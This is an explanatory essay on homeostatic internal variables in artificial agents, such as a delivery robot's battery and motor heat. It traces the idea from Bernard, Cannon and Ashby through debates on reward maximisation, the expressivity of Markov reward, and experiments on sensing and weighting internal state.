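# Homeostatic internal variables in an agent's decisions, and how they differ from a single external reward

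## Agents that must keep internal quantities within limits

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature, water content and blood sugar, steady enough for its tissues to work. Engineers and AI researchers have applied the idea to machines, because a machine that acts by itself for any length of time also depends on certain internal conditions. A mobile robot, for instance, needs charge in its battery and motors cool enough to turn. Battery charge and motor temperature are internal variables, meaning that they belong to the agent's own body or operation and change with both its actions and its surroundings. The agent has to do its assigned work and also maintain itself so that it can keep working, and the theory of homeostatic agents concerns how both needs affect its choice of what to do next. In classical reinforcement learning, the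 branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error, the agent instead learns to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a single number defined by a designer.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels around a small town and earns one credit for each. Its battery holds up to 100 points of charge. The electronics use half a point every minute, driving uses another point a minute, and the robot stops when the charge reaches zero. Its motors warm up as it drives, faster with a heavy load, and fail above 80 °C. A dock near the depot restores four points of charge a minute. Credits can't buy charge or cooling, so a robot with an empty battery is stuck no matter how many credits it has.

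### Homeostasis and negative feedback

The starting idea came from the nineteenth-century French physiologist Claude Bernard, who distinguished the outer world from an animal's internal environment, meaning the blood plasma, lymph and other fluids that surround its tissues. He thought that the activity of plants and cold-blooded animals rises and falls with outside conditions. Birds and mammals carry a regulated environment with them, which gives them what he called, in his last book (1878), a "free and independent life". Bechtel and Bich argue in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2024) that Bernard valued constancy only as a means to that life, and cared that conditions stay fit for the animal's activities.

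The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* in 1926. He chose the Greek root for "similar" over the root for "same" to allow for variation, and he gave his figures as ranges. Human body temperature normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over the day. A person can survive a fall to 24 °C but can't do anything at that temperature, while a lasting 42 or 43 °C is dangerous because certain proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. Blood sugar ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre, and serious symptoms begin only at around 45. Cannon called the range from 45 to 70 the margin of safety. A machine can also have a gap between the level it should maintain and the level at which it breaks down, which gives it time to act.

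Much of this regulation works by negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers a response that opposes it. The standard mechanical example is James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine spins a pair of weights, which move further apart as it speeds up. A linkage connects the weights to a valve, so that this movement reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine. If one part of the linkage were connected in reverse, the governor would amplify each deviation until the engine sped out of control.

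The cyberneticists, who studied control in both animals and machines from the 1940s, took this arrangement as their model of homeostasis and added the set point, a preferred value against which the mechanism compares the present one. According to Bechtel and Bich, textbooks then attributed the set point to Cannon, whose account had not needed it. Some of the mechanisms he described involve no comparison. For example, surplus glucose flows into loose connective tissue when blood levels are too high and returns when they are too low. Physiologists have since objected to fixed set points because fever raises the temperature that the body maintains and hibernation lowers it. Many adjustments also come before the disturbance they offset, which led Sterling and Eyer in 1988 to propose the term allostasis for anticipatory regulation. Some critics deny that the brain stores any target for body temperature.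 This last dispute matters little for a robot, because its designer can set a target directly. The designer must still choose between a target value and a range to stay inside.

### Ashby's essential variables and the homeostat

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined survival in terms an experimenter could measure. An animal survives, on his definition, as long as its behaviour keeps its essential variables within given limits. These variables are closely tied to survival and to one another, so that a marked change in one sooner or later leads to marked changes in the others. Blood pressure is an essential variable because a man whose systolic pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon die, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no such effect. An experimenter can identify essential variables by pushing each variable far from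 its usual value and watching whether the disturbance dies away or keeps growing. Ashby conceded that the division is not sharp and asked only for a rough order of importance. In the delivery robot, charge and motor temperature clearly qualify, scratches on the lid do not, and dirt on the camera lens falls somewhere in between.

Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, and he applied this definition to both shivering and long journeys. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, but a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river to keep the water content of its blood within limits. The antelope's homeostasis therefore depends on its decisions. So does the robot's, because its charge an hour from now depends on where it drives in the meantime.

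Ashby also built a machine to show that such behaviour could arise without anyone arranging the connections correctly beforehand. He completed this machine, the homeostat, in 1948 from military surplus parts (Haug, *The Thinking Machine*, 2016). It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current that moved their magnets and grew with its own magnet's distance from the centre. Under some settings of the connections, all four magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, and under others they swung further and further out. When a magnet had swung out by about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch in that unit moved to new settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations. They kept stepping until they reached a combination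 that brought the magnets back, then stopped because the relays no longer closed.

In one trial with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection to make the unit unstable, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, the switch passed through three settings that failed before the fourth one worked. Ashby called this property ultrastability and compared the machine with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons backwards. An ordinary autopilot connected this way would keep making every roll worse, whereas a homeostat would do so only until its switches began to step, and would level the aeroplane once they reached a suitable setting.

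Haug reports that Ashby considered this return to balance equivalent to the brain's capacity for learning. That seems generous, because the homeostat could compare two settings only by trying them, and every failed try meant another swing towards the limit. Ashby did see that in living things the changes have to start well inside the lethal limits, or the animal dies before the search ends. A robot with 12 points of charge left can make few random detours before it runs out. Later designs mostly replace the blind search with learning or calculation, but many keep Ashby's criterion of success, that essential variables stay within limits.

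### The terms, applied to the robot

The robot's internal state consists of the present values of its internal variables, such as 40 points of charge and a motor temperature of 55 °C. Its external state is its situation in the world, including where it is, which parcels it still has to deliver, and how far it is from the dock. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that actions work mainly on the external state and affect the internal state only through it. To recharge, for example, the robot has to drive to the dock. They also warn that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. *Design for a Brain* gives the example of a mechanic with an artificial arm who is repairing an engine. The arm can be counted as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Similarly, a removable battery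 pack can be counted as part of the robot or part of its environment, as long as the designer is consistent.

From one minute to the next, an internal variable follows a simple account:

next level = present level + effect of action − consumption

Starting from 40 points, a minute of driving leaves the robot with 40 − 1 − 0.5 = 38.5, and a minute at the dock leaves it with 40 + 4 − 0.5 = 43.5. For the motors, driving adds heat, and the heat that escapes into the air takes the place of consumption. In real bodies, the size of these changes varies. A hot motor sheds heat faster than a warm one, and an old battery gains less than a new one from the same hour at the dock. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) lets the next level depend in any way on the present levels, the action and the surroundings, and adds a random term for whatever the agent cannot estimate exactly.

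Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal variables. By this definition, a voltmeter on the battery and a thermometer in the motor housing are enough to give the robot interoception. Candia-Rivera's definition is stricter: a reading is interoceptive only if it registers the agent's condition relative to its limits and helps to shape what the agent does. A charge level that the robot merely transmits to a maintenance office is therefore passive telemetry. In animals, internal readings also change the importance of things outside. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) gives the example of thirst, which makes drinks stand out from everything else in view. Similarly, the charging dock is unimportant to a robot with 90 points of charge, but it should become the most important object around when the charge falls to 15.

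The robot's set points might be 80 points of charge and a motor temperature of 45 °C. Its viability zone, the range of values within which it can keep operating, is much wider. It can run on any charge above zero as long as its motors also stay below 80 °C. A full battery doesn't help if the motors have burnt out, because essential variables can't compensate for each other the way money in one account can cover a shortfall in another.

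A deficit is how far a variable lies below its set point, so a robot with 40 points of charge and a set point of 80 has a deficit of 40. *Hedonic quality or reward?* describes a small humanoid robot that "eats" red plastic balls and "drinks" green ones, with each bite reducing the corresponding deficit by 10 units. The term "deficit" doesn't suit motor heat, because the problem there is being above the set point. A designer can instead track a reserve of cooling that runs low, or use a drive, which is a single number for how far the variables are from their set points in either direction.

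A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, whether a programmer wrote the rule or the agent learned it. Action selection is the problem the policy has to solve. The robot can deliver the next parcel, recharge, or stand still and cool down, but it cannot deliver a parcel across town while it recharges at the dock.

In *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018) treated homeostasis itself as action selection and tested a robot in a laboratory with a conflict much like the delivery robot's. They placed a charging station inside a high-temperature region, so the robot could recharge only by heating up, and marked the station and the region with coloured lamps. The robot recorded which colour of light had coincided with a change in charge or temperature in an associative memory, stored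 as a grid of ones and zeros. To decide which need should govern the robot's movements, its software simulated a flock of points that drifted between two attractors, one for each internal sensor. The attractors' pull varied with the sensor readings. The robot then used its memory to determine which colour to approach or avoid, and was able to charge its battery without overheating.

### Where a designer can put the upkeep

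Artificial agents have needs broadly like an antelope's need for water. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* lists energy, intact sensors and a suitable motor temperature among them. Nobody had to decide how an antelope regulates its water, but the designer of an artificial agent must choose whether its needs take effect in fixed reflexes, the policy or the goal.

A reflex acts without deliberation, as when a circuit cuts the motors at 80 °C or a line of code sends the robot to the dock whenever charge falls to 20 points. Such rules need little computation and are easy to check, but they ignore circumstances. A charge of 20 points allows about thirteen minutes of driving, which is enough if the dock is five minutes away but not if it is twenty. Two reflexes can also conflict. In the arena used by Stovold and colleagues, a low-charge rule would send the robot into the hot region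 and an overheating rule would send it out again, so a designer would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority at which readings. Stovold and colleagues used a component with fixed thresholds as the control when testing their own.

Alternatively, the designer can feed the internal readings into the policy and leave the goal unchanged. The robot's goal is still only to deliver parcels, but if its policy has access to its charge, the distance to the dock and the remaining orders, it can learn to recharge, because a stranded robot delivers nothing. It maintains itself only as far as this helps future deliveries, so a robot due to be scrapped after its current run would have no reason to save its battery. The readings can also change how much the agent explores. Candia-Rivera describes designs in which a worsening internal state makes the agent keep more strictly to the actions it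 rates best, and others in which it makes the agent try more unfamiliar ones. Keeping to familiar actions suits a robot that knows the way to a dock, but would leave it stranded in a strange town with no dock in sight.

The most thorough approach is to write the internal variables into the goal, so that keeping them near their set points counts as success. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes agents whose goal was to keep a battery in balance. They learned to do so, or nearly so, although an agent with very high consumption per step typically remained below the balance point. An agent that used little energy stayed close to the charging stations even though it had plenty of energy to explore, because recharging as fast as possible after any imbalance earned the most reward. A delivery robot with only this goal would keep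 its battery charged but get no reward for delivering parcels. Its designer would have to add deliveries to the goal and weigh them against charge, for example by subtracting a weighted penalty for bad internal levels from the task reward, as Candia-Rivera proposes.

A designer can use more than one of these places. *Design for a Brain* describes how, when an animal's blood sugar falls, adrenaline makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. The same fall sharpens the appetite, which changes what the animal does. A delivery robot could likewise have a thermal cut-out in its motor circuit and a learned policy for deciding when to stop work and charge.

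## What classical reinforcement learning maximises, and four points of difference

Reinforcement learning researchers describe an agent's problem as a Markov decision process. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard definition in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook (2018). At each time step, the agent observes a state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. The delivery robot's state must therefore include its charge as well as its street corner, because its prospects are very different with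 90 points of charge and with 5.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards. A plain sum works for tasks that end, such as a game of chess. A robot that works indefinitely could pile up an infinite sum under good and bad policies alike, so designers usually discount later rewards:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one minute, a credit an hour away counts for about 0.55 of a credit now, and a credit every minute without end adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. This value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Almost all the algorithms learn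 by estimating such values.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its charge is low, recharge. Each can gives a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3 and returns the charge to high. If searching brings in two cans on average, waiting brings in half a can, a search begun on high charge leaves it low half the time, and γ is 0.9, then a robot that always recharges when low has an expected return of about 13.8 from high charge and 12.4 from low. Searching on low charge would give a higher return if the risk of running flat were below about 20 per cent. The penalty for a breakdown equals the reward for three cans, so the best policy accepts the risk when it is low enough.

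Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives. The designer should then reward what should happen and leave the method to the agent. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, might take pieces and lose the game. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) calls the definition of a goal as return maximisation limiting. Researchers also use "goal" for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon.

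### Four contrasts that come apart

Homeostatic agents can differ from classical reinforcement learning agents in at least four respects: whether the reward comes from the designer's environment or the agent's own body, whether it depends on internal variables, whether it is one number or several, and whether the agent can have too much of what is rewarded. Most combinations of these are possible.

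| Measure of success | Where it comes from | Depends on internal variables? | One number or several? | Can there be too much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | Designer's scoring | No | One | No |
| Cans collected, minus rescues | Designer's scoring | Yes | One | No |
| Curiosity bonus | Agent's own predictions | No | One | No |
| Room thermostat's error | Sensor in the room | No | One | Yes |
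| Reduction in drive | Agent's body | Yes | One | Yes |
| A taxi's punctuality and safety | Designer's scoring | No | Several | No |
| Separate errors in charge and motor heat | Agent's body | Yes | Several | Yes |

Curiosity causes the most confusion. Psychologists say that people have intrinsic motivation when they do something because it is interesting in itself. Machine learning researchers imitate this with a bonus for reaching unexplored states or for observations that the agent failed to predict. Yoshida and colleagues class these bonuses with homeostatic rewards because the agent computes both internally, and they suggest using curiosity to help a homeostatic agent explore. Candia-Rivera calls the same bonuses externally computed and contrasts them with variables that track the agent's own viability. Both descriptions are reasonable. The calculation runs inside the agent, but it concerns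 the agent's knowledge of the world and not its charge or temperature. It also has no set point. Each street stops paying once it becomes familiar, which only sends the robot on to the next, and a delivery robot with no other reward could explore until its battery died. Even as an account of human curiosity, bonuses for surprise fall short, according to the blog essay *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*

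Conversely, a goal can have a set point without having anything to do with the agent's survival. A room thermostat set to 20 °C is an example. Its error is a single number, which is equally large at 15 °C and 25 °C. But the room is not part of the thermostat, and the device keeps working whether the room is warm or cold.

Any agent that maximises return prefers more reward to less. If the reward is a reduction in drive, however, the agent can have too much of the thing rewarded. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, the same meal earns a positive reward when the animal is hungry and a negative one when it has already eaten enough. With a set point of 80, the delivery robot would earn a positive reward for charging from 40 points to 60 and a negative one for charging from 80 to 100. Each parcel, by contrast, earns one credit however many the robot has already delivered. Discounting limits the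 total return, but another parcel still adds to it.

Classical reinforcement learning can handle rewards that depend on internal variables. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), object that learning models often give each outcome a fixed reward, although a food pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a sated one. They propose combining the internal and external states into one larger state. A robot with 100 charge levels and 500 locations would have 50,000 combined states, and the reward for docking could be large at charge level 10 and zero at level 80. The result is still a Markov decision process. Keramati and Gutkin warn that the number of combinations makes learning nearly impossible in practice unless the algorithm exploits the structure of the problem. For example, the streets connect in the same way whatever the charge, so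 the robot shouldn't have to relearn the map at every charge level.

### What counts as external

The source of the reward is the hardest of the four differences to pin down, because Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary around the decision-maker rather than the body. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors or an animal's muscles and skeleton. They also place the reward outside the agent, even when part of its body computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. If the delivery robot could write "80" into its own charge register, it could get the maximum reward even when its battery was flat.

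By this convention, a reward computed from battery charge is as external as a credit for a parcel. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still struggle to earn it, much as people can understand how a Rubik's Cube works without being able to solve it.

The useful distinction, then, is whether the reward refers to the agent's body. Even when it does, a robot's designer still has to choose the set points and the formula for drive, as evolution did for animals. Candia-Rivera argues that internal variables influence an agent in ways that cannot be reduced to externally defined objectives. That is hard to reconcile with his own weighted penalty, which a designer could subtract from the task reward in any Markov decision process whose state includes the internal levels.

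### The dispute over one number

In *Reward is enough*, the best-known defence of a single reward, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They distinguished this from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether a reward can represent every goal. They claimed that pursuing even one simple reward in a rich enough environment would produce perception, planning, language and other abilities.

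The main illustration in *Reward is enough* (2021) is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the location. The paper also suggests battery life or survival as the single goal of an artificial agent, so its hypothesis allows a reward that depends on the body. As practical evidence it cites AlphaZero, a program that developed openings, tactics and endgame play in Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It offers no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn in richer settings. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis too vague to mean much and said it was supported by assertion instead of specific evidence.

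Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted reward maximisation but wanted a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that no weighting will select certain good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for deliveries and 0 for spare charge, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With weights w and 1 − w, the balanced policy always gets 4, while the better of the two extremes gets at least 5. No choice of weights makes the balanced policy score highest, though it may be the only one that keeps the robot both useful and running.

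They also argued from biology. The brain values food more as hunger rises and drink more as thirst rises, so the relative value of meeting each need keeps changing. Pain requires an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. These facts count against giving food a fixed value, but they don't rule out a single numerical reward, because a reward that takes the internal state as an input can change food's value from moment to moment, as Keramati and Gutkin's does. Vamplew and colleagues note that although evolution selects only for reproductive success, the animals it produced pursue food, water, company and sex, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. Evolution's single criterion therefore doesn't support the case that a single reward is enough.

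Their practical argument seems stronger to me than I would first expect from the biological one, and it holds even if one number is enough in principle.

It is usually easier to specify several rewards than to design one that captures everything that matters. An agent that learns about deliveries, charge and noise separately can also adapt quickly when the designer decides that noise matters more, whereas an agent that has only received the total has no record of which part came from noise. The two sides disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues called problems with several objectives special cases, while Vamplew and colleagues answered that a single reward is just a vector of length one.

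### What a single reward can express

Mathematical work on the reward hypothesis has made part of this dispute precise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer can use reward to convey a task to a learning agent. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. The designer can use only Markov rewards, which depend on the latest step and not on the earlier history. The paper proves that some tasks of each kind have no suitable Markov reward.

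One example from Abel and colleagues can be adapted to a robot that circles past two docks and should stop at exactly one of them, whichever it is. Suppose its state records only which dock it has reached. If stopping only at the first dock and stopping only at the second are both optimal, then stopping and passing must be equally good at each dock, so stopping at both or at neither is also optimal. Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found sets that no reward could express under nearly all the conditions they tried. Their algorithm efficiently determines whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and constructs one if it does.

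The problem with the two docks arises because the state omits battery charge. If the state includes it, the designer can reward stopping when charge is low and penalise stopping when charge is high, so that the agent stops at exactly one dock. An internal variable can thus record what the agent has already consumed.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and proved that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

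- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some odds between A and C are exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor that depends only on that step.

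The factor in the last axiom acts as the discount, and in this theorem it may vary from step to step. The theorem applies both to an agent's own goals and to those of a designer who observes more than the agent does.

Continuity is a serious restriction for an agent that has to stay alive. Suppose the designer ranks any improvement in the robot's chance of survival above any number of parcels. Surviving with ten parcels is better than surviving with five, which is better than running flat. But no gamble between ten parcels and running flat is equal in value to a certain five, because even a one-in-a-million risk of running flat makes the gamble worse. The can-collecting robot satisfies continuity only because the penalty for a rescue is finite, at three cans.

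Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose the delivery robot must finish the day with at least 20 points of charge on average, and otherwise deliver as many parcels as possible. Plan A delivers 5 parcels and finishes on 20 points. Plan B delivers 10 but finishes on 10 points, below the limit, so A is better. Suppose the robot instead has an even chance of following either its chosen plan or plan C, which delivers nothing and finishes on 30 points. A with C averages 2.5 parcels and 25 points, while B with C averages 5 parcels and 20 points. Both now meet the limit, so B with C is better because it delivers more. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a scalar reward excludes goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that whether such cases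 refute the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for problems with several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the rewards' long-run totals. Outside a few trivial cases, this excludes giving one total absolute priority, maximising the worst total, and maximising one total once another has reached a threshold. A homeostatic agent's Markov reward still need not be a weighted sum of its internal levels, because the state can contain those levels at every step. For example, a designer can reward the robot each minute according to whichever of its charge and cooling reserves is lower, although this doesn't rank policies by the worse of two lifetime totals.

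Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for caution about risk. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed 5 credits to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion across all possible sequences of events. This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences, because their definition lets the environment, and hence the reward, depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough to guarantee that a reward of this kind exists, since it can equal the change in the history's value after each step. However, the agent or designer may then have to remember everything that has happened. The theorems therefore restrict Markov rewards more than they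 restrict single-number rewards in general.

They also concern rankings of policies more than the behaviour a robot finally settles on. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some Markov reward can make any one policy optimal if that policy always chooses the same action in the same state. They still care about the ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward must also order the imperfect ones correctly. Designers can instead use specialised algorithms, which already handle many tasks with several objectives or aversion to risk, and Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that some vector of rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Logical specifications are another option, but they also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*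 (2023) shows that in a deterministic environment, one common logic can only sort deterministic policies into two classes, so it cannot rank three policies in order.

Some instructions concern what the agent could do, such as "always stay able to reach the dock". In a known town, a designer can calculate how much charge the robot needs at each corner and penalise it for having less, but those penalties would be wrong in a town with docks elsewhere. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can express such a task in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments, unless the instruction doesn't really refer to what is possible.

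## Why internal variables must be both sensed and given weight

A designer who has found a reward that expresses the right goal still has to make the robot's battery influence what the robot does. The robot must sense its charge, and its charge must count for something when it compares actions. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The best action depends on the agent's internal state.
2. The view of the outside world does not reveal that state.
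3. A policy can respond only to what it observes.
4. A policy chosen for its results will respond to a difference only if the difference affects how those results score.

If an agent's policy depends only on what the street looks like, the agent must act the same way on a given street whether its battery is full or nearly empty, and in one of those cases it will be wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call this partial observability, because the agent's observations don't reveal the full state. A battery gauge supplies the missing information. But if running out of charge doesn't lower the agent's own measure of success, the agent has no reason to act differently when the gauge reads low.

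### Four robots at a junction

Suppose the delivery robot repeatedly reaches a junction where one road leads to the next job and the other to the charging dock. The junction always looks the same, but the robot's battery is high on half of its visits and low on the other half. Taking the job gives a reward of 10 if the battery is high, but if it is low the robot breaks down, for a total reward of −100. Charging gives a reward of 0.

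A robot that senses its battery and gives the breakdown its full weight works when the battery is high and charges when it is low. It averages (10 + 0)/2 = 5 a visit. Without a gauge, the same robot has to follow one rule for both cases. Always working averages (10 − 100)/2 = −45, and always charging averages 0. Choosing at random doesn't help, because working with probability p averages −45p. The robot's best rule is therefore to charge every time, which avoids breakdowns but gets no work done.

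A robot that gives breakdowns no weight values a job at 10 whatever the state of its battery, so it always takes the job. It breaks down on half its visits, with or without a battery gauge.

| | Battery sensed | Battery not sensed |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakdown has weight** | Works on high, charges on low: average 5, no breakdowns | Always charges: average 0, no breakdowns |
| **Breakdown has no weight** | Always works: average −45, breaks down on half its visits | Always works: average −45, breaks down on half its visits |

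How much the gauge helps depends on how often the battery is low. If it is low on 2 visits in 100, a robot without a gauge should always work, for an average of 7.8 a visit. A gauge would raise this to 9.8. The gauge adds most, about 9.1 a visit, when the battery is low on one visit in eleven, because a robot without one then gains nothing on average from working.

Poor sensing also makes it more important to get the weight right. A robot with a perfect gauge makes the same choices whether it counts a breakdown as −100 or −1, since either is worse than charging. If a robot has no gauge and counts a breakdown as −5, working has an expected value of (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, so the robot always works and keeps breaking down. The weight can also be indirect, as when a robot rewarded only for jobs learns that a breakdown makes it miss later ones.

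*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such conditions exactly. It represents decisions as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects and separate nodes for the agent's decision and its utility, the number the agent maximises. An observation is material if removing it lowers the best expected utility the agent can reach. The gauge at the junction is material because removing it lowers that utility from 5 to 0. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision under some change in that variable.

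*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) lists what a diagram with one decision needs for such an incentive to be possible. Arrows must lead from the variable to something the agent observes, and from the decision to the utility. The observation must also carry information about the utility that the decision and the other observations don't already supply. Cutting the wire to the gauge breaks the path from the battery to an observation. Deleting the breakdown from the utility leaves the gauge working, but its reading no longer carries any information about the utility.

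An agent can respond to a variable without observing it directly. *Agent Incentives* gives the invented example of a program that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences grades, so the best predictor responds to race even though race isn't an input. Without the school as an input, it would no longer respond to race. A robot without a gauge might likewise respond to its battery through a headlamp that dims as the charge falls. However, the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If a job on a low battery still earned 1, every arrow would remain, but the best policy would be to work every time.

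### Watching a partner starve

Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the same four combinations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Their variable was another agent's energy, which they could connect to or disconnect from a learner's observations and reward. They took the idea from studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh.

In the simplest environment, one agent, the possessor, has access to food and the other, the partner, does not. Each has high or low energy, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the partner's. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor always observes its own energy and earns reward for reducing its own drive. Yoshida and Man then varied its connection to the partner:

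- In the "none" condition, the possessor neither observes the partner's energy nor gains from it.
- In the "cognitive" condition, it observes the partner's energy, but its reward ignores it.
- In the "affective" condition, it doesn't observe the partner's energy, but its drive includes half of the partner's drive.
- In the "full" condition, it has both the observation and the coupling.

Over 20 training runs per condition, possessors in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Possessors in the "affective" and "full" conditions kept both agents going. The "affective" possessors, which were coupled but lacked the observation, passed food very often and oversupplied the partner, much as the junction robot without a gauge charges on every visit. The "full" possessors, which had both, were more likely to pass food when the partner's energy was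 low.

A second environment put the food at one end of a row of five positions and the partner at the other. Energy was now continuous, with a set point of 0. Each agent lost 0.003 per step and gained 0.1 from a meal, and the episode ended if either agent's energy went outside the range from −1 to 1. A meal therefore lasted one agent about 33 steps, while fetching and delivering one took about ten, so the possessor could easily feed both, but possessors without the coupling still didn't.

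In a third environment, both agents moved around a field, and an occasional accident left one unable to move until the other fed it. Agents rescued their partners only with the coupling. Yoshida and Man describe one rescue in which an agent collects food, returns to its immobile partner and gets it moving again. The "affective" agents had some information about their partner's condition here, because their observations included flags showing whether each agent could move.

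In one sense the result was guaranteed, since the coupling wrote the partner's welfare into the reward. The failure of observation alone is more informative, because the episode ended if the partner starved, which gave the possessor an indirect stake in the partner's survival. But the possessor was rewarded for reducing its own drive, so once it was near its set point, a longer episode added almost nothing to its reward.

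Yoshida and Man also removed the possessor's direct access to the partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The possessor learned to decode its own expressions and then applied the decoder to its partner's. In the row of five positions, possessors that could only observe, using either the raw expression or the decoded energy, kept both agents alive for about 350 steps on average, close to the 333 steps that an unfed partner lasts when it starts at the set point. The average was 2,147 steps with the coupling alone, and 2,625 or 2,812 with both coupling and observation, depending on the form of observation.

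The margins of error on the coupled results overlap, so the experiment supports the need for weight much more strongly than the need for sensing. The possessor lost little here by feeding a partner that didn't need it, whereas the junction robot loses a job each time it charges unnecessarily.

Giving a variable weight also depends on measuring it. When Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained, the coupling used wrong values for the partner's energy, and the average fell to 1,628 steps with the coupling alone and to below 1,200 with both. In the earlier runs, the simulator had supplied the true value to the reward even when the policy didn't receive it. A designer who wants to penalise a low battery during training likewise needs a way to measure its charge, even if the finished robot has no gauge.

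### What can stand in for a gauge

The robot at the junction can estimate its charge without a gauge if it remembers how long it has been driving. The delivery robot uses 1.5 points a minute while driving, so 40 minutes after leaving the dock with a full battery it has about 40 points left. A timer would therefore serve it almost as well as a gauge. The premise that a policy responds only to what the agent observes must be widened to include what the agent remembers. In a partially observable problem, the agent can use its past observations and actions to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in, and choose its action from that.

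Hayes (2026) notes in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* that recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, can learn to approximate such beliefs. Hayes trained agents to gather three resources and avoid three threats on a 7 × 7 grid before their energy or their 40 steps ran out. After Hayes removed every feature that explicitly described energy, the agents' internal activity still showed whether energy was low. However, the agents received an energy reading at each step, so the result shows that information about energy had spread through the network but leaves open whether memory could have replaced the reading.

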